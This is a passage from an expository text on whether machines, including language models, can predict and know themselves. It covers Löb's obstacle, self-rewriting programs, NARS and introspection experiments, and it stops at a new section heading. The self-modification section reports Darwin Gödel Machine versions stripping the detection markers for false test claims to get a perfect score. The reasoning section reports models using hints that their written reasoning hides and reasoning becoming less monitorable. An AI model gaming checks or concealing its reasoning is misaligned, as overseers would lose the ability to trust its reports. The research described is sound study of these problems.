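A program's text usually stays the same while it runs, but its memory keeps changing. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. Suppose an engineer reserves m of those bits, where m is less than n, to record the state of the whole memory. The record has only 2ᵐ possible forms, so it can't distinguish all 2ⁿ states.

With three bits, the memory has eight possible states, from 000 to 111. If the first two bits are the record, the record has four possible forms: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The record 01 occurs in both 010 and 011, so it leaves the third bit open. A cleverer code wouldn't help, because four records can't distinguish eight states. Adding a fourth bit doesn't help either, because the record can then have three bits but the whole memory has four.

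This limit doesn't apply to the program text because there is only one text, so the record doesn't have to distinguish it from alternatives. The limit also doesn't apply if the memory uses only some of its possible states. If the third bit always equals the first, only 000, 010, 101 and 111 occur, and the first two bits are enough to identify each of them. A trained network may have similar regularities. Six numbers were enough to describe the activity of the 5,000-unit artificial network mentioned earlier. A network that regular could keep a small, accurate record of its own activity.

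The limit also concerns a program's record of its present state. A deterministic program that saves its starting state and inputs can replay a run later and, given enough time and spare memory, recover everything about it. But the replay has states of its own, and the program would need another replay to inspect those.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a physical machine can't fully predict its own future. According to Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, two of his three arguments rely on limits to what the machine can describe about its own describing and how much information about itself it can contain. They set these limits aside by imagining a predictor with unlimited memory, perfect measurements and as much computing power as it needs, and then identify an event that even this predictor can't forecast correctly.

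### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes a simple version. A superintelligent predictor must forecast which of two bulbs, red or blue, will light at noon, and announce its forecast at 11:59 by pressing a red or blue button. A small circuit called the Negator detects which button the predictor pressed and lights the other bulb. Even if the predictor knows every detail of the circuit, its forecast will be wrong.

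In the notation of Rummens and Cuypers, P is the forecast and A is the action, and each is either 0 or 1. The forecast is correct if P = A, but the circuit makes A = 1 − P. A correct forecast would therefore require P = 1 − P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. The action can still be predicted. If the predictor outputs 0 whenever it finds no solution, anyone who knows this can work out that the action will be 1. The predictor can work this out too, but it can't announce the answer without making it wrong.

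A machine can act against its own prediction of what it will do. A robot could write down at 11:59 whether it will turn left or right at noon, read the note, and turn the other way. It could also do this without the note, because by Kleene's recursion theorem a program can obtain its own text, run a forecasting program on it, and do the opposite of the forecast.

The philosopher Michael Scriven proposed a similar case in 1965, in which the person who wants to avoid prediction calculates the forecast himself. David Lewis and Jane Richardson objected a year later that Scriven had assumed both sides have time to finish their calculations. The avoider can't defy a forecast if he has to act before he can finish calculating it. Rummens and Cuypers get around this by requiring the predictor to make the forecast at a fixed time before the action and reveal it. But time is still a problem for a program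 that tries to forecast itself by running a complete copy, because the copy also begins by running a copy, and none of them ever reaches the decision.

The halting problem, which goes back to Turing's work of 1936, has the same structure. The problem is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose a program H always did this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that obtains its own text and runs H to determine whether D will stop. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. H is wrong about D in both cases, so no such H exists.

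Takács reports that the philosopher Victor Gijsbers derived the paradox of prediction from Turing's theorem in 2023, which would make the paradox purely a matter of logic. Rummens and Cuypers attribute it to forecasts being physical events with effects of their own. Takács sides with Gijsbers. However, Turing's theorem is about programs with unlimited memory, and the Negator needs only a few parts. A three-bit machine without inputs must have stopped or repeated a state after eight steps, so an outsider can decide whether it will ever stop by watching it for eight steps. But if a machine this small reads forecasts and does the opposite, the outsider still cannot give it a true forecast of its next action. The physical explanation therefore seems better for finite machines.

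### Forecasts that can still succeed

The paradox disappears if the forecast doesn't reach whatever makes the decision. Rummens and Cuypers explain this by counting equations. In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the initial state already determine both the forecast P and the action A. Requiring P = A adds a third equation without adding an unknown, so there may be no solution. An observer outside the world makes a forecast P* that affects nothing inside it. Requiring P* = A also adds an equation, but P* is a new unknown, so the requirement can always be met.

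Every real predictor is part of the world, but many affect what they predict too little to make their forecasts wrong. An astronomer's calculations have no noticeable effect on Jupiter's orbit. A machine could keep a forecast from affecting its decisions by storing it in a file that its decision process can't read. The chess program that runs its move-choosing routine early correctly predicts its next move because printing the move doesn't change it.

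A physical agent can predict some of its own behavior. For example, a program can print "my next output will be 7" and then print 7. Rummens and Cuypers also describe a machine that always does what the forecast says, so any forecast about it comes true. Takács argues that a predictor that affects the system it predicts becomes one system with it. Takács also claims that a physical agent can't predict itself, which is too strong given these examples.

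Takács also takes the paradox to refute scientific determinism, defined as the view that scientific methods could in principle calculate every event in advance. The Negator refutes this view if the calculation must take place inside the world and its result must be announced. It doesn't refute the more common view that the present state and the laws of nature fix the future, because the example works even if that view is true.

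Forecasting with probabilities helps in some cases. Let p be the announced probability that the robot turns left. If the robot turns left whenever p is below 0.5 and right otherwise, every forecast is badly wrong. But if it resists only mildly, turning left with probability 0.9 − 0.2p, a forecast of 0.75 is correct, since 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75. A correct forecast always exists if the robot's probability of turning left varies continuously with p, but it may not be informative. For a robot that turns left with probability 1 − p, the only correct forecast is 0.5.

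A machine could also estimate by experiment how likely it is to take an action, as Anthropic did when it restarted Mythos 5 from the same point many times. If 83 out of 100 copies took the action, the machine could expect to take it about 83% of the time in the same situation, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Like an outside observer, it would learn how often it takes the action but not why. The estimate might also stop being accurate once the machine had read it, because the copies in the experiment had not read it.

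A program's behaviour is often easy to forecast when it is limited. A theorem Henry Rice proved in 1951 extends Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do, so no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever send a message. But a program that has no means of sending messages won't send one. A chess program with a ten-second limit on its search can safely forecast that it will move within eleven seconds, even if it can't predict which move it will make.

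The British scientist Donald MacKay used self-defeating forecasts to defend free will in 1960. Suppose a scientist examines your brain and calculates that you will choose porridge over prunes. If you came to believe the forecast, your brain would no longer be in the state the scientist based it on. MacKay concluded that your choice is logically indeterminate until you make it, even if your brain is a deterministic machine.

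Rummens and Cuypers object that MacKay counts a forecast as true only if it would stay true after the person it describes heard and believed it, which is not what people usually mean by truth. They also deny that freedom requires unpredictability or follows from it. A circuit built to do the opposite of whatever is forecast isn't free, and a man who helps his neighbour fix a shed is no less free because someone expected him to. MacKay may still be right that a forecast can be correct for an observer and useless to the person it describes, but this depends on how the person reacts, since someone who can't stand prunes will choose porridge whatever the scientist says.

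### Whether a system can prove its own reasoning sound

Popper's remaining argument relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorems about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. Gödel showed that if a formal system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list, it can't prove every true statement about numbers. It also can't prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer to predict whether it will later be able to answer a question of this kind about the information it has at that time. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a machine that responds to every mathematical question with an error message, which is easy to predict.

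Gödel's theorems limit what a system can prove, but they don't by themselves rule out self-knowledge, because someone can know things without proving them from fixed axioms, as a driver knows that her brakes work. A system that can't prove its own consistency can still store its own axioms, check any of its proofs, and record its past actions. A system like NARS, which revises its beliefs as it gets new evidence and tolerates contradictions among them, isn't the kind of consistent formal system that the theorems describe.

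In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that bears more directly on self-trust. Let T be a formal system of the kind Gödel considered. Trusting T means accepting, for any statement S, that if T proves S, then S is true. Löb's theorem states that T can prove this only for statements S that it can already prove.

The proof constructs a sentence that refers to itself, much as Kleene's theorem constructs a program that refers to itself. Assume that T proves "if T proves S, then S".

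1. Let L be a sentence that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then S".
2. Suppose T proves L. It can then also prove that it does, by checking the proof. Since L amounts to "if T proves L, then S", T can combine the two and prove S. T can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
3. By the assumption, T proves "if T proves S, then S". So T proves "if T proves L, then S".
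4. But this is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L, and it can prove that it has.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves S.

Gödel's result about consistency follows if S is a false statement such as 0 = 1. If T proved its own consistency, it would prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and so would also prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

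The theorem creates a problem for a machine designed to improve itself safely. Suppose the machine reasons in T and takes only actions it has proved safe. It designs a faster successor that also reasons in T and follows the same policy. The machine could try to argue that the successor will act only on proofs of safety, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor will therefore be safe. But it can't prove the middle step in T for actions that T can't already prove safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. The machine may be able to prove that a weaker system is sound and give that to its successor, but the successor would then need a still weaker one for the next generation.

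One response is to use probabilities instead of proof. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, in the long run, treats its own later probabilities as reliable. It needs far too much computation to be practical.

Even if a system could prove that its own reasoning is sound, the proof would not show that the system is reliable, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that one. People check a calculator by comparing its answers with other calculations, and a machine can check its own reasoning in the same way.

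### Machines with open code

None of these limits prevents a machine from knowing itself much better than people know themselves. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected that machines could do this in *Why People Think Computers Can’t* (1982). He believed that people are barely aware of what happens in their minds and mostly guess at it. A programmer could give a machine ways to examine its own mechanisms while they are working. The machine might be too slow to keep up with itself, but Minsky thought keeping records could solve this.

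He also thought self-knowledge might prove necessary. A robot that doesn't know its own abilities may start projects it can't finish, and one that understands how it solves easy problems may be able to adapt its methods to new ones. In 1982, the obstacle was that no program had enough common sense to understand even the simple AI programs of the time.

Yudkowsky developed this idea around 2001 in his writings on "seed AI", a system that starts out modest but understands its own design well enough to improve it, and can then use those improvements to make more. People can't see or rewrite their neurons, but a seed AI could read its source code, and Yudkowsky suggested giving it a sense for code comparable to human vision.

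Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first described in 2003, is a precisely specified program that can rewrite itself. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its environment, and its goal. While one part of the program works on the current problem, another searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search, but only after it has proved that making the change now would serve its goal better than continuing to search.

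This standard is very high, and Schmidhuber accepted that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove useful. The proofs also depend on the axioms, so a wrong axiom about the surroundings could lead to a proof that a harmful change is an improvement. Finding the proofs would also take a very long time. *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012) surveys programs that write programs for themselves and places the Gödel machine among the methods that assume unlimited time or memory. If a machine has ten basic actions, there are 10²⁰ different programs of only twenty actions.

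Later work has mostly replaced proof with testing. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming assistant that rewrites its own code and keeps new versions that do well in tests. Its score on a set of software repair tasks rose from 20% to 50%. The assistant improved the code around its language model, but didn't change the model's weights. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop it from falsely claiming to have run its tests. Some versions removed the markers used to detect these claims and got a perfect score without solving the problem.

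The unchanged weights point to a gap in the argument from open code. Minsky and Yudkowsky were thinking of programs whose parts have functions a reader could understand. Thórisson and colleagues recommend building such systems from very small parts, because a large part hides a complicated structure that the system would have to work out. But neural networks, whose smallest parts only multiply and add, show that small parts help only if someone, or the machine, can also understand how they combine.

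### What NARS can observe about itself

Minsky did not expect complete self-knowledge. He wrote that no part of a mind could know everything happening in the rest, and he compared the conscious mind to an executive who has time only for summaries. Wang makes this limit central to his theory, and his program NARS shows how it works in practice.

NARS handles events inside itself in much the same way as events outside. In each of its short working cycles, it selects a concept, a task and a belief, derives new tasks from them, and records which concept it selected and which task led to which. Wang and colleagues explain that the system can later use this record to answer questions about what it has been thinking about or where a conclusion came from. It also has operations that act on its own reasoning, such as doubting a belief by lowering the belief's confidence, or turning its attention to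 a concept that no new task has brought up.

NARS's concept of itself starts with the operations it can perform and grows with experience. In one example, NARS receives a report that it is wondering whether cats are animals. When someone then asks what it is, it answers that it is somebody who wonders whether cats are animals. In normal use, NARS generates such a report itself, but only when it considers a question with a high enough priority.

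NARS also calculates how closely events match its goals, and uses the resulting number to decide which tasks get resources. At first, this happens outside its experience, so it can't reason about the number. A special operation can turn the number into a statement about how satisfied the system is. After running away from a wolf, NARS reported that it was relatively satisfied, with a frequency of 0.65. When asked how it could be satisfied, it answered that running away from a nearby wolf would satisfy it. Because the report of satisfaction depends causally on the internal number, it meets the definition of introspection given earlier, at least for this one value.

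NARS cannot observe much of itself. Its inference rules and memory-management routines are written in an ordinary programming language, not the formal language it reasons with, so it can neither examine nor change them. It also misses most of what it could in principle observe, because a fixed-size buffer holds its recent experience and much of what passes through gets too little attention to have any consequences. Wang and colleagues write that NARS is aware of only "the tip of an iceberg". It can observe some internal quantities, but only imprecisely. According to *Self-awareness and self-control*, a section of Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the operations that monitor reasoning use terms such as "high" and "low" instead of the actual numbers.

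What NARS does observe can also mislead it. In another example, the system learns that Michael sold a car and then became rich. It concludes, with low confidence, that selling a car makes people rich, and when its own goal is to be rich, it adopts the goal of selling a car. It also uses the order of events to form beliefs about which of its ideas cause its actions. If a hidden routine regularly produced an idea and then an action, NARS would probably conclude that the idea had caused the action. More experience might not correct this mistake, because the two would keep occurring together.

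Wang concludes that a system's understanding of itself is "never finished or completed". The system can't fully specify the conditions and effects of its own operations, so it can't always predict the results of its behaviour or fully explain its past actions.

Some of these blind spots are design choices. An engineer could translate the rules of inference into the system's formal language and give them to it as information, though it still couldn't change them. Wang and colleagues also consider giving NARS even more access to itself, by letting it watch itself run at the level of machine instructions. They argue that it would then have two descriptions of itself, one from its internal experience and one from the instructions, with no exact translation between them. They derive this from their theory of meaning and don't test it. But a rough translation may be good enough for many purposes.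 For example, a robot that has learned that its "hungry" signal goes with a low battery can recharge when the signal appears.

Limited time and memory are a better reason to expect self-knowledge to stay incomplete. If a system spends one step recording each step of its work, it has half as much time for the work, and the recording steps are still unrecorded. This doesn't conflict with what Minsky expected, because a machine could know far more about itself than any person does and still miss most of its own activity.

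The shortage is also worse at some times than at others. A robot crossing a road can't stop to study its own reasoning while a car approaches, but a chess program could spend the night replaying every step of the previous day's games. This might give it a complete record of how it chose a particular move and, with enough work, perhaps an explanation. But if the program learns from what it finds, it will change slightly, and the explanation will describe the earlier version.

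## What language models can report about their own workings

When NARS reports that it is relatively satisfied, Wang and his colleagues know which internal number the report comes from, because they wrote the operation that turns the number into a statement. Nobody wrote such an operation for a language model. Training may have produced one, or it may only have taught the model how people talk about themselves.

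### Why asking is not enough

Language models learn from text that includes diaries, interviews and novels in which people describe their thoughts, so a model can give a fluent account of its own thinking without examining anything inside itself. Post-training makes its answers even harder to interpret, because developers may have rewarded the model for denying that it has thoughts, or for discussing them with interest. Even a true statement is little evidence that the model has examined itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer only because its developers trained it to.

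Researchers test whether a model's reports about its own workings show causal dependence and privileged access. For causal dependence, they change the model's activations while keeping the text the same, and see whether the report changes. For privileged access, they give an outside observer the same text and see whether the observer can describe the model's workings just as accurately.

A model's apparent knowledge of its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses among likely next words, failed the test of privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan found a model that could correctly identify its temperature after writing a sentence. Siyuan Song and colleagues then varied the style of the sentence separately from the temperature. Whatever the setting, the model generally reported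 a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. A different model that saw the same request and sentence could infer the temperature just as well, so the original model had apparently judged the setting from its text.

### A wrong explanation of a right answer

In 2025, Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic used circuit tracing to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. One estimates the sum, and the other computes the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is about 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer is 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

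When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the method children learn at school. According to that answer, it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

The model's explanation, carrying the one, is a correct way to add 36 and 59, and it would convince anyone who saw only the conversation. But it is false as an account of what the model did, because the model used a different method. A likely reason is that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition from different parts of its training text. Any method that produces 95 helps it predict what follows "36 + 59 =", while knowing how people describe carrying helps it predict a textbook. Neither kind of text requires the explanation to match the method, so more training on both won't necessarily make them match.

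One example isn't enough to tell how often such mistakes happen, but it shows why they are hard to catch. The researchers knew the explanation was false only because they had already traced the circuit.

### What written reasoning leaves out

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers may be able to explain part of how it got the answer without introspection. If it writes down the carried 1 when adding two numbers and then uses it, the written sum may be how it gets the answer. But something it never writes down can also influence the answer.

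In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often models' reasoning mentions a hint that influenced their answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, the hint had very probably caused the switch. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in most of the settings its reasoning mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

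These figures come from models of early 2025, and a model can easily use a hint without mentioning it, because a hint takes no working out. Written reasoning should be more informative when a problem is too hard to solve without it, because the model then has to write out more of the steps it relies on. But newer models do not necessarily give fuller accounts. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that it shows a reader less about what the model is doing.

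### Models that predict themselves

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour can. They trained Llama 3 70B to answer questions about its own hypothetical replies, such as what the second letter of a reply would be. They also trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same facts about Llama's replies. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. The models did poorly when the replies were long, such as stories.

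Llama seems to have had some information about itself that GPT-4o lacked. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that a model could get this result by simulating its own reply and reading off the letter, much as the chess program predicts its next move.

Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald looked for the same kind of advantage in knowledge of language, testing 21 open models that they had not trained for the task. A model's knowledge of grammar shows in the probabilities it assigns to sentences. For example, it may assign a higher probability to "the keys to the cabinet are here" than to "the keys to the cabinet is here". The researchers also asked each model directly which sentences were grammatical. If a model can consult its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The models often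 answered correctly, but their answers did not show this closer match, so they seem to have had no special access to their own probabilities.

Song and colleagues suspect that Binder's result is one case of a broader pattern in which models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, since every model is most similar to itself. Lindsey accepts that a model has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but does not think these experiments show that it has any awareness of its own processing. The finding that trained models can predict themselves unusually well still stands, but it is not evidence that they can explain themselves.

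### Labels taken from inside the model

In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations each sentence produced in a language model. They then showed the model examples with their group labels and asked it to label new sentences. The model did better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

Singh and colleagues objected that a model might be able to predict the labels from the sentences. Some of the labels came from a classifier that had learned to separate ordinary actions, such as telling a baby you love her, from wrongs, such as telling her you hate her, so a model could recover these labels by judging the actions. They therefore shuffled the moral labels before training the classifier. The new labels still depended on the model's activations, but no longer on anything meaningful in the sentences, and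 the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

Other labels came from the main ways in which the activations varied. Simple classifiers given only the vectors for the input words, before the model had processed them, predicted these labels about as well as the model did. Singh and colleagues found a similar result for a study of whether models can identify which of two conflicting facts they believe more strongly. Classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models, without any indication that the names came from a false claim about a capital city. The earlier results therefore don't establish privileged access.

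Ji-An and colleagues had also reported that models could control their activations. Their models had to imitate sentences with a certain label, which they could do by writing something kind. Aoki and colleagues ruled this out by telling models to repeat the same sentence 50 times, once per turn, while trying to raise a score. A classifier set the score by measuring, for example, how positive the model's activations were. The models were not told this and had to find out by trial and error, as people do in experiments where a circle on a screen grows or shrinks with their brain activity.

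Aoki and colleagues compared sessions that rewarded one kind of activation with sessions that rewarded the opposite kind. The difference was in the right direction and statistically significant in 45 of 120 settings, but it was small in all of them and inconsistent across models and subjects. Positivity also rose in sessions with random scores, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. Failing such a hard task doesn't prove that a model lacks control. Lindsey found that when he told Claude models to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, their activations moved towards that concept. But the instruction named the target, so the models did not have to discover anything about their own activations.

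### Injecting a concept

In his main experiments, Lindsey tested for causal dependence by putting a concept directly into a model's activations. To represent bread, for example, he recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted their average for the same request about other words. If two activations were 3 and 1 for bread and averaged 1 and 1 for the other words, the difference would be 2 and 0. At a strength of 2, he would add 4 and 0 to those activations while the model processed a prompt unrelated to bread. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether the model detected one.

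A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported detecting an injection and correctly identified the concept. It also had to report the detection before naming the concept, because a model that had just written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, but among the other models, more capable ones weren't reliably better. Lindsey ran these tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may have different rates.

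Lindsey found that injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, which suggests that they do not simply bias the model toward yes. In one of many failures, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", then added that the ocean was calm. Even in successful trials, it often described how the injected thought felt, and the experiment could not confirm those descriptions.

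In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the word appeared, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread after the word, did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to check its earlier activations when judging what it meant to say. The experiment also shows that it can easily be wrong about why it said something.

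### Where the ability comes from

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the injection experiment with models whose weights are public. The table compares three versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B.

| Version of the model | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported an injection when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| After training on text only | about 40% | 42.3% |
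| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After post-training, with the tendency to refuse requests removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The version trained only on text reported an injection just as often when there was none, so its reports carried no information. Post-training made the reports rarer but much more reliable. In a later OLMo model, whose makers published copies from each stage of training, this change came from preference training, which shows a model a better and a worse reply to the same request. Training on good replies alone did not produce the change.

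The third version had lost the activation pattern that makes a model refuse requests. Its high detection rate suggests that ordinary post-training teaches models to deny having internal states, even when they have some information about those states. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. By default, the model denied that a concept had been injected, although its intermediate layers contained clear signs of detection, which weakened towards the final layers. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

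Such a document could also lead a model to simply agree with it, but then false alarms should have risen too. Given these results, a model's plain denial is about as weak a form of evidence as its plain claim. The 20% Lindsey measured may therefore reflect how readily Opus 4.1 reports what it detects, as well as what it can detect.

### What the model detects

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that two large open models detect an injected concept without being able to identify it. The models' wrong answers were unrelated to the injected concept, and the most common one for both models was "apple". They think the correct answers come from the injection itself, since adding the concept of bread to a model's activations makes it more likely to write "bread" whether or not it has detected anything.

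Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take their results as evidence that their model was not just reacting to noise. The model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, while perfect identification would carry about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9). So the answers depended on the concept, but this may be because the injection made the right word more likely.

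Singh and colleagues questioned whether Lindsey's experiment shows that models can detect changes to their activations. Altered activations always make a trial unusual, so a model could succeed by reporting anything unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. The researchers didn't alter the activations in these trials, yet Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought. When the researchers added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart. Gemma 3 27B also failed. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude because outsiders can't alter its activations.

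In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that noticing an internal disturbance is introspection, as long as the report depends on the disturbance and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard, because a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are large would detect many injections without representing anything about the system's own states.

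The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. The definition used so far requires only that a report causally depend on the state it describes, so even that simple rule might count as introspection about the size of the activations. But it would not be introspection about tampering, because other things can make activations large. The open models had the same problem with the prompts about obsession. Their reports depended on something internal but wrongly described it as someone having altered their activations.

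### Finding the altered position

A model may need very little access to its own workings to notice an injection. Zou and colleagues investigated this by injecting a concept into a model's activations at one of ten positions, or at none, and asking the model to name the position or answer "none". Three models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. The researchers used only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so accuracy would probably be lower for other concepts.

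The researchers traced the answers to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one place in the text to another. A small group in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a change, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers gave the middle group activations from an injection at one position and the later heads activations from an injection at another, the model usually named the second position. When they restored the middle group to normal activity, the model tended to answer "none", even though the later heads still had information about the position. The report therefore depends on at least two processes, and one can block the other.

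Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found that the position of an altered sentence is easy to read from a model's activations. They altered one of nine sentences in the input of OLMo 3 32B and trained a simple classifier to identify it from the activations at the point where the model would answer. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected by chance. After the model's training on text, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

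The classifier also scored 37.2% on an untrained network with random weights. So a large change to one sentence leaves a trace at the end of the prompt because of the network's connections alone, and training only has to get the model to use that trace. The model's accuracy also depended heavily on where the researchers made the change, falling to 37.7% when they made the same relative change a few layers later.

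Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model that can find an altered sentence can't necessarily explain its own reasoning. The addition case supports this, because nobody injected anything into the two routes that produced 95. The model had no unusual trace to find and would have had to describe a process that was working normally. The injection results still show that some models' reports depend causally on internal changes that the text doesn't reveal. There is much less reason to think that these models monitor their own thinking in general.

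### Training models to report on themselves

If training doesn't usually teach a model to explain itself accurately, developers could train it to do so directly. In 2025, Belinda Li and colleagues used interpretability tools to collect facts about a model, such as what some of its features responded to and which words in a prompt had affected its answer. They then trained models to state these facts. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This may again be because the other model worked less similarly to the one being explained.

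Adam Karvonen and colleagues used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations that researchers feed into them. An oracle can sometimes recover information that the original model has learned but not written down. Geiping (2026) notes in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that such decoders are separate from the model they describe, and that the model has no access to their output.

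Geiping wanted a model to report its current state, much as a person can tell where an arm is without looking. He worked with models that have many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each piece of text. He would ask, for instance, which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". The conversation doesn't contain the answer, and in a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right.

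Each training update can change which expert the router selects, so an answer recorded earlier in training may no longer be correct. Geiping therefore took the correct answer from the same run of the model that he was using to train it. The models learned to name the selected expert, some more accurately than others, and to answer some questions about their next-word probabilities. They did not learn to report what share of the total weight the leading expert had received. Their general abilities hardly changed.

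These reports may still be calculations from the text. The text and the weights together largely determine which expert the router selects, so a model could learn to predict the selection without detecting it. Tiny rounding differences allow a better test, because they sometimes change which of two nearly tied experts is selected while the text stays the same. In those cases the model named one of the two, but was right about which one no more often than chance. When Geiping forced the router to choose differently, however, the better-trained models did better than chance, so their reports seem to depend partly on the actual selection.

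### Accurate reports that nobody trained

Accurate reports can also appear without direct training. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make choices for 100 fictional people with randomly generated preferences. Suppose Gregor Samsa, choosing a washing machine, gives noise a weight of −2 and price −1. On scales from 0 to 1, a machine with noise 0.2 and price 0.9 scores −2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.9 = −1.3, and one with noise 0.8 and price 0.3 scores −1.9, so the model should choose the quieter machine. The training data included the choices but not the weights.

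Partway through training, the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences. But when the researchers asked it to state the weights behind its choices, its answers correlated at only about 0.25 with the preferences its choices revealed. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The preferences were random and each question came in a new conversation, so the model couldn't have got the weights from common sense or by looking back at its choices.

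Atkinson and colleagues think the accurate reports appeared when training had moved the information to earlier layers, where the parts of the model that put things into words could use it. When they trained only the early layers of a smaller model that had reported its preferences badly, its reports improved. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues took up a related, more general question: which of its representations a model can put into words.

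The researchers then looked for a way to identify accurate reporters without checking their reports. For each of 64 models, they estimated how much each trained component contributed to making choices and to stating preferences. The average similarity between the two patterns of contributions was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, where 1 means the patterns are the same. A mechanism shared by the two tasks in accurate reporters would explain the difference. But all the accurate models were built on the later version of the 32-billion-weight model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so other differences between the versions may also have affected the results.

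### Studying a copy from outside

A model could also learn about itself without introspection, by using a researcher's tools on a copy of its own weights. It could change the copy's activations, rerun it from the same point, or trace its circuits. Anthropic took a step towards this in 2025, when agents built on Claude used interpretability tools to search another Claude model for a goal that researchers had trained into it, and sometimes found it.

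A model that studied a copy of itself would base its conclusions on experiments, so people and other models could check them. It might also work faster than human researchers, which would help with Wiener's worry about explanations that come too late. But the tools would miss the same things whether a model or a person used them, and an experiment on a copy doesn't necessarily show what the original is doing at that moment. If Claude 3.5 Haiku could read the diagram of its two routes to 95, it might stop claiming that it had carried the 1, but an unrelated model with the same diagram could correct the mistake just as well.

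## Whether knowing oneself depends on understanding others

A language model that ran experiments on a copy of itself would learn about itself the way it learns about any other system. Several philosophers and psychologists think people know their own minds in a similar way, using the skills they use to understand others. If they are right, and the same is true of machines, a learning machine that can't understand others can't understand itself either.

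### Social understanding turned inward

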